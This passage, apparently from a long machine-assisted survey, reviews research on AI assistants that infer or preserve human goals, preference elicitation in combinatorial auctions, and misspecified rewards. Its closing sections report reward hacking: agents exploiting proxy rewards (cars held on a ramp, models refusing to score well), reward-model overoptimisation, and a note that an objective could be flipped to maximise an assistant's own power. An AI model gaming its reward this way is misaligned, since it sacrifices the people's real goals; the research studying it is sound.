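The assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which material belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. During training, it chooses each move by simulating many continuations in which the person acts as predicted, and averaging the score over the houses the network predicts are possible. A standard learning method had to learn both to predict the house and to help build it from the same noisy scores. Its early blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version of that method built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%.

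Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation. One learned to predict the person's next move, much as code-completion software does. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to copy an expert human helper. The table shows how all three assistants did with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
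|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The recordings of the expert covered only nine building sessions, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero and with a real expert, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the assistant that copied an expert at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the real expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

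These measures don't directly show how much of the house the assistant had worked out when it began to help. The scoring rule suggests that it could have been very little. If a block has probability p of belonging in an empty cell, placing it gains

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average. It is therefore worth placing once it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the assistant has no idea what the rest of the house looks like. In one game, the assistant watched the person outline the foundation and then dug it out. In another, it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the others at that height.

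General knowledge of houses doesn't seem to have been enough to help. A version of AssistanceZero with no memory of earlier moves made no useful contribution on average, even though it could see the current building and who had last changed each cell. Laidlaw and colleagues note that some jobs, such as adding the final decorations, require specific information about the goal.

### Increasing what a person can do

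An assistant can also try to help without guessing the goal, by increasing the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of I(A ; S | s)

where s is the current state, A is a sequence of actions she could take, S is the state they lead to, and I is the number of bits that A reveals about S. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each sequence has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone whose way is blocked to all but two has 1 bit. An assistant that maximises empowerment would clear the way without knowing which room she wants. It would gain nothing by opening a door that is too small for her, or a second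 door to the same room.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses *effective empowerment* instead:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the action the person takes at time t, s⁺ is a state some time later, and γ discounts later terms. The calculation uses the person's actual behaviour rather than the behaviour that would give her the most influence.

In the earlier wheelchair example, the woman chose the garden over the laundry room about 94% of the time. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because she can reach two rooms. Her effective empowerment for this choice is about 0.33 bits, because her choice is predictable. Adding a button for a roof terrace would raise her empowerment to about 1.6 bits, but if she never pressed it, her effective empowerment would stay the same. Effective empowerment therefore reflects some of her tastes through her habits, even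 though the assistant never learns a reward function.

The 2024 paper proves that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The average is over people whose goals are spread evenly across all possible states, and the proof assumes that every state can be reached. The theorem guarantees nothing for a particular person, who might want something the assistant has made harder to get.

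### Clearing obstacles and steadying a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated person surrounded by four heavy blocks in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she was going. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that tried to infer her goal from her movements.

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
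|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Considers two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Considers two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave them no further evidence about her goal. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but it took nearly twice as many steps as an assistant with a short, correct list of goals.

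Du and colleagues then had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, while software adjusted their controls. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the software used a rough substitute, the variance in where the craft ended up after ten random sequences of actions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the software's reward included this variance and 17% when it didn't.

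The software had some information about what players wanted, because in both conditions it received a reward for landing at the right site, though it wasn't given the site's location. Players said the software steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters. They rated their overall control higher with the empowerment term, but the difference wasn't significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of survey questions.

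The 2024 method learns from experience which later states tend to follow which actions, instead of sampling random sequences. It did about as well as Du and colleagues' method in a grid with two obstacles. With five or more obstacles, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The 2024 paper also tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the method scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred a reward function and 5 for the older empowerment method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 8.4, compared with 6.0 for the random assistant. The assistant trained with the method learned to wait there until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

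All the people in these tests were simulated. In the cramped kitchen, the assistant that inferred rewards did much worse than one that acted at random, so beating it isn't good evidence that inferring rewards is a bad approach in general.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. The effective empowerment of a programmer's next words can't exceed their entropy, so predictable text gives her little influence over the program. The assistant should write that text for her and stop when she has a real choice to make.

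To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points. From each point, they took the longest continuation whose probability, estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to write that much and then stop. This required no ratings from users, and the programs also came from a language model.

On average, this training nearly tripled simulated programmers' success rate on difficult problems, compared with ordinary imitation training. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people spend 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One had received the training, and the other was the same language model without it, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

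| Measure | Empowerment training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more, a statistically significant result. Sixty-one percent found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily have been chance. The averages imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the main benefit was probably fewer unwanted suggestions rather than more code written for them. None of these measures shows whether people finished their programs sooner.

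Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to how the program works. If a programmer wants something unusual, the assistant may confidently write the usual thing instead. The assistant doesn't need to know her goal, but it relies on what programmers in general tend to write. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only competitive programming problems, and that other code may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

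### Other people in the room

An assistant that gives one person more control can leave someone else with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling software that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

The tests used small grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. The assistant's reward depended only on the user. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

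| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the version that inferred goals did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that this version treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already modeled those movements as random, so it gave the assistant less reason to freeze the bystander.

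So whether a more powerful assistant did more harm to the bystander depended on its objective. But the comparison with a random assistant may make the 27% look better than it is. A random assistant that can freeze people will presumably freeze the bystander sometimes, which makes it a weaker baseline.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's control. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get, and that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

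The 2024 paper warns that changing a single sign in the objective would produce an assistant that minimises somebody's power, such as a political opponent's. Ellis and colleagues add that someone could train an assistant to increase its own power. They say their methods avoid this risk by focusing on collaboration between people and AI. Their objective does avoid it, but someone else could still use a different one.

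### When reaching a goal means giving up options

People often have to give up options to get what they want. When Du and colleagues put too much weight on empowerment, the *Lunar Lander* software overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. Hovering kept more options open than landing, which ends the flight. In a more serious example from the 2024 paper, having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

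Effective empowerment may reduce this problem because it doesn't count options that a person never uses. The problem remains, however, because the couple may have traveled often before they decided to have a child. The 2024 paper lists this conflict as perhaps the main risk of the approach and doesn't offer a solution.

Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid, an assistant that had mistakenly blocked the person's goal could have switched to maximising her empowerment, which would have moved the block away. With the lander, the assistant would need to stop preserving the player's options once it was clear where she wanted to land. It would therefore need to know at least enough about her goal to tell when she was ready to commit to it.

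Even counting options involves a judgement about which differences matter. Du and colleagues' definition gives about 10 bits to a choice among 1,000 hotel rooms that differ only in their door numbers, and 1 bit to a choice between going home and staying abroad. A designer can tell the software to ignore door numbers, but only by assuming that the traveller doesn't care about them.

The experiments worked best when the assistant could remove an obstacle or do a routine step and the person could do the rest. The person in the grid walked to the goal herself, and the programmers made their own design decisions. An assistant that has to book a whole holiday alone can't leave the important choices to the traveller. It could renew her passport without knowing where she wants to go, but every non-refundable ticket uses money and time she could have spent on something else, so an assistant that only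 tried to preserve her options might never book anything.

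## Auction experiments and real auctions

Bidders in experiments and real auctions communicate far less than in Nisan and Segal's worst case, where two bidders must communicate more than a million numbers to divide 20 items. An auctioneer who can divide the items well after hearing only some of the bidders' values is like an assistant that knows only some of a person's values, but enough to make the decision at hand.

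### Skipping the values that can't matter

Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, measured how many questions an auctioneer needs to find the best division and prove that no other is better. They considered four kinds of question:

- A *rank query* asks which bundle is the bidder's first, second or third choice, and so on.
- A *value query* asks what a bundle is worth.
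- An *order query* asks which of two bundles the bidder prefers.
- A *bound-approximation query* asks the bidder to spend a little more time estimating a bundle's value and then report a tighter upper or lower limit.

The auctioneer assumes that extra items never make a bundle worse, so each answer also limits the values of other bundles. In the earlier example, Ann values a table at 60, chairs at 20 and both at 100, while Ben values them at 30, 50 and 70. Suppose the auctioneer has heard all these values except Ben's for the table. Ben values both items together at 70, so he can't value the table alone at more than that, and giving him the table and Ann the chairs is worth at most 90. Giving Ann the table and Ben the chairs is worth 110, so the auctioneer doesn't need to ask Ben about the table.

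An auctioneer who asked for values in random order asked almost every possible question. With two bidders and ten items, asking only about bundles that a bidder might still receive in the best division reduced this to 17% of the possible questions. An older method, which asked about whichever bundle appeared in the most remaining divisions, needed between half and all of them.

Order queries helped a little. When answering one took a tenth of the effort of stating a value, alternating between order and value queries reduced the total effort from 361 units to 324. Rough estimates also saved effort, because most bundles could be ruled out without knowing their exact value.

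As the number of items grew, bidders had to reveal a smaller share of their information under every method except random questioning. The savings generally persisted with more bidders, but they shrank for rank queries. The number of questions can still rise as the share falls, because each new item doubles the number of bundles. If a new item also reduced the share by a fifth, the number of questions would rise by 60%.

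These results depend on how Hudson and Sandholm generated the valuations. They had no real data, and they rejected existing generators, including the widely used Combinatorial Auction Test Suite, because each simulated bidder wanted relatively few bundles and could have just listed them. Their own generator goes through the bundles in random order and gives each a random value, subject only to the rule that adding items never lowers a bundle's value. The savings therefore can't come from simple preferences. But random values tend to be far apart, which makes poor divisions easy to rule out, whereas many divisions are nearly tied in Nisan and Segal's hard cases.

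### Letting a model choose the next question

When there are many items, learning even a small share of the bidders' values takes too many questions. For two bidders and 20 items, asking for 1% of the values takes about 21,000 questions. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2019) therefore limits the number of questions and uses software to predict the values bidders haven't reported.

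*Fourier Analysis-based Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) describes an auction in which each bidder first reports values for some random bundles. The software fits a model of each bidder to these reports and finds the division with the highest predicted total value. Each bidder then reports what their bundle in that division is worth, and the software updates the models and repeats the process. The final division depends only on values that bidders have reported, so a bad prediction can't directly determine who gets a bundle, though it can lead to a wasted question.

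*Efficiency* is the total value of the chosen division as a percentage of the highest possible total. In a simulated sale of 98 radio licences to ten bidders, this method reached 96.4% efficiency with 500 questions. The *combinatorial clock auction*, which many governments have used, reached 94.2%. In this auction, bidders name the package they want at the current prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of any item that too many of them want. Bidders can then submit sealed bids for other packages.

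*Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) argues that value queries are too burdensome for bidders in most real auctions, and uses only demand queries, in which bidders respond to prices. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) use 40 demand queries followed by 60 value queries. The table shows the percentage of the best possible value that each design lost after 100 queries per bidder.

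| Simulated auction | Demand, then value queries | Value queries only | Demand queries only | Standard clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 0.00 | not reported | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| Local synergies | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Many regions | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

The last row is the most realistic test, modelled on a 2014 Canadian auction. The order of the questions matters because a demand query makes the bidder consider every bundle, which is useful when the software has no information yet. A value query gives an exact figure for one bundle. Reversing the order lowered the result by up to five percentage points. Soumalias and colleagues also prove that in some auctions no number of demand queries can guarantee much more than half of the best total.

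More answers sometimes made the result worse. In the local-synergy auctions, the standard clock auction was more efficient on average after five rounds than after 100. The theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't apply here, because the clock auction treats the highest price at which a bidder asked for a bundle as the bundle's full value, when it's only a lower limit. For the same reason, switching to value queries initially reduced efficiency by 7.3 points in the many-region auction. Asking each bidder first to value the bundle they were currently due to receive prevented this drop.

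Soumalias and colleagues tuned their settings for the value-query stage separately for each type of simulated bidder, so the low losses may not carry over to unfamiliar types of bidder.

An auctioneer who always picks the price most likely to end the auction can waste rounds. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one item and two bidders, whose values are 2 and 1 (25% likely), 4 and 3 (35%), or 6 and 5 (40%). The auction ends when exactly one of them wants the item. A price of 5 has the best chance of ending it immediately, but if it fails, nobody wants the item and the auctioneer can't tell which of the two lower pairs is correct. A price of 3.5 is slightly less likely to succeed, but if it fails, the auctioneer can work out the bidders' values from whether both or neither want the item. Starting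 at 3.5 takes 1.65 rounds on average, compared with 1.85 for starting at 5.

They prove that this gap can grow without limit. In a version with 1,000 possible pairs of values, the short-sighted method takes 334 rounds on average and a better one takes at most ten. Their trained software learned the better opening in the small example. In larger simulations, where each bidder wanted only one bundle, it mainly saved computing time, and an older method needed fewer rounds in three of the four kinds of auction.

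### Language models as go-betweens

A language model can also estimate a bidder's values from a short conversation. In Huang, Lock and colleagues' *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), each bidder has a software *proxy* that keeps a list of bundles and their estimated values. The auctioneer uses these lists to propose a division of the items and prices. If a bidder is dissatisfied, their proxy updates its list, asking the bidder another question if necessary, and the auctioneer makes a new proposal.

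A traditional proxy, which learns only from structured questions, needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency. Using a language model just to choose the questions barely reduced that number. When the model also estimated the values of bundles the questions hadn't covered, four interactions were enough, and starting with one open question reduced this to two. The reduction therefore came from the model's inferences, such as that someone who wants an iPad may also want a pencil for it. However, a combined design needed about ten more interactions than the traditional proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

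These auctions were small, with three bidders and six familiar items such as headphones, jams or scooters. The proxy estimated a value for every possible bundle, which is easy for 63 bundles but not for the quintillions possible in a large auction. GPT-4o mini also ran both the proxies and the simulated bidders, which may have made the bidders' tastes unusually easy to guess. A model from another company interpreted the bidders' written descriptions in much the same way as GPT-4o mini, but Huang and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

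*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to allocating university courses, also with simulated users, and recommends careful testing before any university adopts it.

### How many packages companies bid on

In 2013, Britain sold 28 lots of radio spectrum, which the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, says could form about 15,000 packages. Limits on how much spectrum one company could hold reduced this to 750 for the largest bidders. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2017) reports that Vodafone submitted sealed bids for 94 packages and Telefónica for 11. The seven bidders averaged about 40.

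The gap was much larger in Canada's 2014 auction of 98 licences. PolicyTracker's *Canadian 700 MHz auction* cites an estimate of 109 quintillion possible combinations, though spectrum limits ruled out many of them. Bidding took 108 rounds over 22 working days. The rules allowed each company a few hundred package bids, but bidders generally didn't use them all, according to *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017). In the next Canadian auction, held in 2015, the 11 bidders submitted 2,239 bids, about 200 each.

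One explanation is that the companies' values were simple. Most of Vodafone's 94 packages were variations on 20 MHz of low-frequency spectrum, and two small British bidders wanted only one kind of licence. A company that needs a certain amount of spectrum in a certain band may have little reason to list hundreds of alternatives.

Another explanation is that reporting values takes too much work. A company may need a new business plan to value each package, so it might omit many that it would gladly buy. The auction treats an omitted package as worthless to that bidder, but Kroemer and colleagues doubt this was true in the British sale.

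A laboratory experiment helps to separate these explanations because the researchers assigned the values. Unlike real companies, the bidders didn't have to work out what the packages were worth. Each of the four bidders could bid on up to 2,400 packages, but they submitted an average of only 8.3 sealed bids. The auction reached 89.3% efficiency, compared with 98.5% for an older format in which bids on single licences add up. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to missing bids. A short list of bids is therefore weak evidence that a bidder's values are simple.

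Strategic bidding complicates both explanations. A company may bid on a package it doesn't want in order to make a rival pay more, or bid for less than it wants in order to keep prices down. The clock auction also caps a company's sealed bids based on what it chose in earlier rounds. In the experiment, 57% of the sealed bids had a cap below the bidder's true value.

The Canadian records are also hard to reconcile with fixed values. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent bidding, the telecoms company Bell scored 0.93 in the clock rounds of the 2014 auction, but 0.42 once its sealed bids were included. *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, which draws on experience of advising bidders, says the format was supposed to require bids on only a handful of packages but made bidding decisions very complicated in practice.

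The records show how little companies communicated, probably both because their values were simple and because reporting them took effort. The records don't show whether this was enough to find the best division, because nobody outside the companies knows what the packages they left out were worth to them.

### What makes real preferences easier to learn

Many items in spectrum auctions are interchangeable. The 28 British lots could form about 268 million packages if every lot were unique, but only about 15,000 are distinct. A licence's value also depends largely on a few things, such as how much bandwidth it provides and how many people live in the area. A model can therefore learn about many packages from one answer, whereas in the hard cases behind the exponential bound, an answer gives no information about most other packages.

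Auction designers also use this kind of structure deliberately. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) notes that practical auctions limit how bidders can express their preferences because unrestricted preferences could take too long to communicate.

When bidders' values are simple enough, an auction can work with very little communication. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022), in *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms*, study auctions of a single item with a very large number of bidders. They set each price by running a small auction among a random sample of the bidders, which makes most of the others drop out immediately. The average bidder needs to send only slightly more than one bit. The same holds for a small, fixed number of items if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

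These advantages may not last when the items are unfamiliar. Interchangeable items would still reduce the number of questions needed, but a language model might have little basis for guessing how someone feels about a kind of plan that nobody has tried. The person may not know either, and a company asked to value an unfamiliar technology might have no business plan to consult. None of these studies tested bidders on items they didn't understand.

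Hudson and Sandholm's experiment comes closest to showing what an auctioneer can do without such knowledge, since their random valuations had almost no structure to learn. The experiment assumed that extra items never make a bundle worse, because a bidder can throw away what they don't want. Without that assumption, they point out, an auctioneer who asks only for values would have to ask about every bundle, because any bundle left out could be worth an enormous amount. The assumption is reasonable for radio licences, which a bidder can leave unused, but it is often false for an assistant's actions. For example, a business owner can't discard an email the assistant has already sent to her largest customer.

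## Experiments with stronger optimisers and incomplete value models

An assistant whose reward leaves out something a person cares about may still serve them well as long as it can't do much. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, such an assistant will eventually make the person worse off.

In the model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. The assistant has a reward that covers fewer than L attributes, and it keeps changing the world until it can't increase that reward.

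If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the assistant could still convert some of it into more of a rewarded attribute. That may or may not be bad for the person. It eventually takes her below any given level of value, whichever attributes the designer chose, if two conditions hold:

- Moving far enough from the present state in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for her.
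- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when total value and total resource use are each sums over the attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute adds less value per unit of resource than the one before.

### An example with two attributes

Suppose a business owner cares about how fast her staff finish orders (x) and how carefully they check them (y), both measured in steps above or below today's level. The staff have enough spare time for two more steps in total, so x + y ≤ 2. The value to her is

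10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Each step up gains half as much as the one before it, and each step down loses twice as much as the one before it. The assistant's reward depends only on speed.

| Speed (x) | Checking (y) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 7.88 |
| 4 | −2 | 5.94 |
| 6 | −4 | −6.02 |

At first, the assistant helps by using the spare time. After that, it can speed up orders only by cutting back on checking. The best possible state has one step each of speed and checking and a value of 9. Measured against that, the assistant's regret rises from 0.25 in the second row to about 15 in the last.

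If a regulation kept checking at or above today's level, the assistant would stop at 8.75, and the omission would hardly matter. The reward is the same in every row, so a value becomes relevant here only because the assistant can do more.

The theorem's first condition matters too. If the value to the owner were 2x + y, every step moved from checking to speed would gain her 1, so a reward for speed alone would never lead to a loss.

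Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below its starting level.

An omission can also matter when nothing is scarce. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that if two actions are equally good under the training reward, but one is better by the values that reward leaves out, an assistant can choose the worse one and still be optimal under that reward.

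### Limiting impact and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the assistant leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in its reward is then a gain for the person, provided the reward values the listed attributes correctly. In the example, the assistant would stop at 8.75. But it is hard to make an assistant preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

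The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At 8.75, one more step of checking would gain the owner 0.5, while one less step of speed would lose her 0.25. She therefore replaces speed with checking in the reward. The assistant trades one step of speed for one of checking and reaches the best state. She has to stop it there, because if she reacts too slowly, it goes on to ruin speed. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant doesn't waste resources. If it might, the safest course is to switch it off at once.

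Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies leads to the best possible state, under standard assumptions about diminishing returns. At each stage, the reward covers only two attributes, the one where extra resources would help the person most and the one where they would help least, and the assistant keeps everything else fixed. The assistant's value model therefore never contains more than two attributes at once, even if the person cares about hundreds. But she has to know which two to choose each time, and over many stages she may tell the assistant about most of what she values.

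### A reward written before anyone knows the options

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward must contain if the designer writes it once, without knowing which outcomes the assistant will be able to bring about. They define a safety threshold between the value of an uninformed policy, such as acting at random, and the much lower value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above this threshold, the reward must contain at least

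(1/p) × D

bits about the designer's values. Here p is the chance that a capable assistant could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is most often achievable. D measures how far the threshold is above what an arbitrary goal would achieve.

Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If each outcome is achievable at most one time in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, because the designer must provide a long list of fallbacks. The much lower log₂ bound given earlier assumed that someone already knew which plans were possible.

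The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, the same lack of structure that made the worst auctions so hard. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but assume that all the outcomes in a group become possible or impossible together. If the assistant could nearly always reach some outcome in a particular group, 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would be tiny.

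New policies can only make outcomes easier to achieve, so they can raise p but never lower it. According to this formula, a more capable assistant therefore needs a longer reward only if D grows faster than 1/p shrinks.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a little information about the designer's values can be useful if the assistant optimises weakly enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

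### Stronger agents with the same wrong reward

At least three things could explain why a stronger optimiser does worse by a person's true values. The reward may leave out a feature the person cares about, it may give the right features the wrong weights, or a learned reward model may misjudge outputs unlike those it was trained on. Only a failure of the first kind directly shows that more values become relevant as the optimiser's ability grows.

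In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents of different sizes the same wrong reward, called a *proxy*, and measured the true reward separately. They built nine proxies across four simulated tasks.

| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
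| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Video game | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
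| Diabetes | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Making the agents larger lowered the true reward in only one of the four cases with wrong weights, although longer training also lowered it in the video game where smooth movement had too little weight. The epidemic task is the clearest example of a missing feature, because its reward left out the political effects of restrictions. The larger agent kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions earlier, but this was politically damaging because the public could not yet see many signs of infection.

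The abrupt falls are worrying because they are hard to predict from the behaviour of small agents. In one traffic task, small agents let their cars join the highway, while larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. But the people in the stopped cars never got to work. Pan and colleagues tried several ways of detecting such changes by comparing an agent with a trusted one, and each did poorly on at least one task.

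Greater ability sometimes helped. In the video game with a penalty for shooting, larger agents shot less but survived longer, and so scored higher on the true measure.

Most of these comparisons changed the size of the agent's neural network, not the actions available to it. In the epidemic task, every agent could only tighten, loosen or maintain the restrictions, but the larger agents found better sequences of these three actions. This better planning was enough to make the political cost relevant.

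Pan and colleagues came closer to changing only the options in one test. They kept the network the same size and let an agent in the traffic simulation choose its acceleration more precisely. The true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. However, the traffic proxies had wrong weights, a substitute measure or limited coverage, so this wasn't a clean test of a missing feature either.

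### When larger models exploit a reward less

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. They trained models to answer questions about images, or refuse if a question was risky. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from the correct answer. A much larger model judged the results. The researchers measured changes in quality on a ten-point scale, comparing each trained model with itself before this training.

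| Model size (billions of parameters) | Reward hacking without the answer check | Average quality change with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | +0.21 |
| 4 | 33.2% | +0.48 |
| 8 | 19.1% | +0.01 |
| 32 | 18.3% | +0.22 |

Without the answer check, the reward lacked an obviously important feature. Larger models exploited this gap less, but even the largest gave worse answers than before in 54.9% of comparisons. Adding the check made the average change positive at every size.

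Adding another feature to the reward didn't always help. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded mentions of visual evidence, but checked for them only by keyword, hacking in the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. On a separate chart task, hacking fell when a language model judged whether the evidence matched the image. A broader reward is therefore useful only if the system measures the extra features properly.

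*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a language agent that was rewarded for brevity during training. The agent learned to explore too little on tasks that required several tools, and the timing of its anticipatory actions, which the reward didn't cover, drifted between rounds. To remedy this, the developers rewarded different things on different types of task, and rewarded brevity only where it did no harm. This is a case of missing features, but the developers didn't vary the agent's ability, so it doesn't show whether a stronger agent would have needed more features in its reward.

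### Reward models pushed too far

Developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its scores to improve a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly for those scores. Asking people for enough judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the judgements instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those judgements.

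They optimised against these smaller models in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The true score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

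reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the true score would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and picking from more would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

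Larger reward models and more data led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Using a larger language model didn't increase over-optimisation. The true score peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion, and the gap between predicted and true scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues caution that they tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring them higher after extra length stops helping. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. However, the smaller reward models received the same text as the large one, with no features removed. The experiment therefore shows how a model can give the wrong weight to features it has access to, rather than how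 many features a stronger assistant needs. It also doesn't measure differences between the large reward model's scores and what people want, which is where a missing human value would appear.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length.

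Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the gain in true reward over the original model is at most

σ √(2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) })

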